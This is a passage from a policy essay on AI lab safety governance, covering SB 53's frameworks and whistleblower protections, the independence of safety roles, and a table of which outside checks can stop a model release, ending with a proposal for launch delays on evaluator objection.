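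The Code also contains a rule on independence. One way to meet the commitment is to give the support and monitoring role to a senior executive who is not also in charge of core business such as research or product development. At OpenAI, the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research. If Glaese held the support and monitoring role, that would be hard to reconcile with the Code's model, but OpenAI may have given the role to someone else.

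The Code calls for the people who hold these responsibilities to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This would make it harder to weaken a safety team by cutting its budget. But what counts as enough is open to argument, and the company makes the first judgement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers internal use of their models as well as public releases, and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

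SB 53 doesn't require a safety team with any power over releases, but its protection for whistleblowers may be more useful. If employees who assess or manage the most serious risks have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, their company may not punish them for reporting it. The danger has to be catastrophic, which the law defines roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel for reports and tell their directors about them every quarter.

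This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's own policy, since a specialist who merely thinks a model is too dangerous may have something to report under the law. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to a newspaper.

*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, records that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and then publicly criticised the company's approach. He argued that specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Legal protection for staff who raise concerns is of limited use if they believe that colleagues will ignore what they report.

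### Who could stop a release?

The table sets out what each of these outsiders and internal critics can do.

| Check | Can see | Can tell | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors, where a company has them | Potentially all internal records | The board | No |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report, with very few cuts | The public, except for secrets | No |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not model designs or customer data | The public, with narrow cuts | No |
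| Evaluators in OpenAI's pilot | Code, documents and some staff | OpenAI in full; the public in summary | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
| Safety staff in California | Their own work | Managers and government | No |
| California's attorney general | Published frameworks and reports from companies and staff | The courts | No, but can seek fines |
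| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if necessary | Companies and the public | Yes, within the EU |

The European Commission is the exception because the AI Act lets it demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so it is more likely to use these powers after a launch than before one.

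Other outside evaluators need someone with the authority to act on their findings. At OpenAI that could be the board's safety committee, which can halt a launch, so it matters whether evaluators can take their full findings straight to the committee. At Anthropic the board and the Trust seldom have a vote on releases, so the findings would normally go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the release.

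A company could close much of this gap without giving outsiders a veto. It could agree that a written objection from its embedded evaluators delays a launch for, say, two weeks, during which the board has to decide whether to proceed and has to record its reasons. The evaluators could then make the board consider a danger before the release, and the board would remain responsible for the decision.
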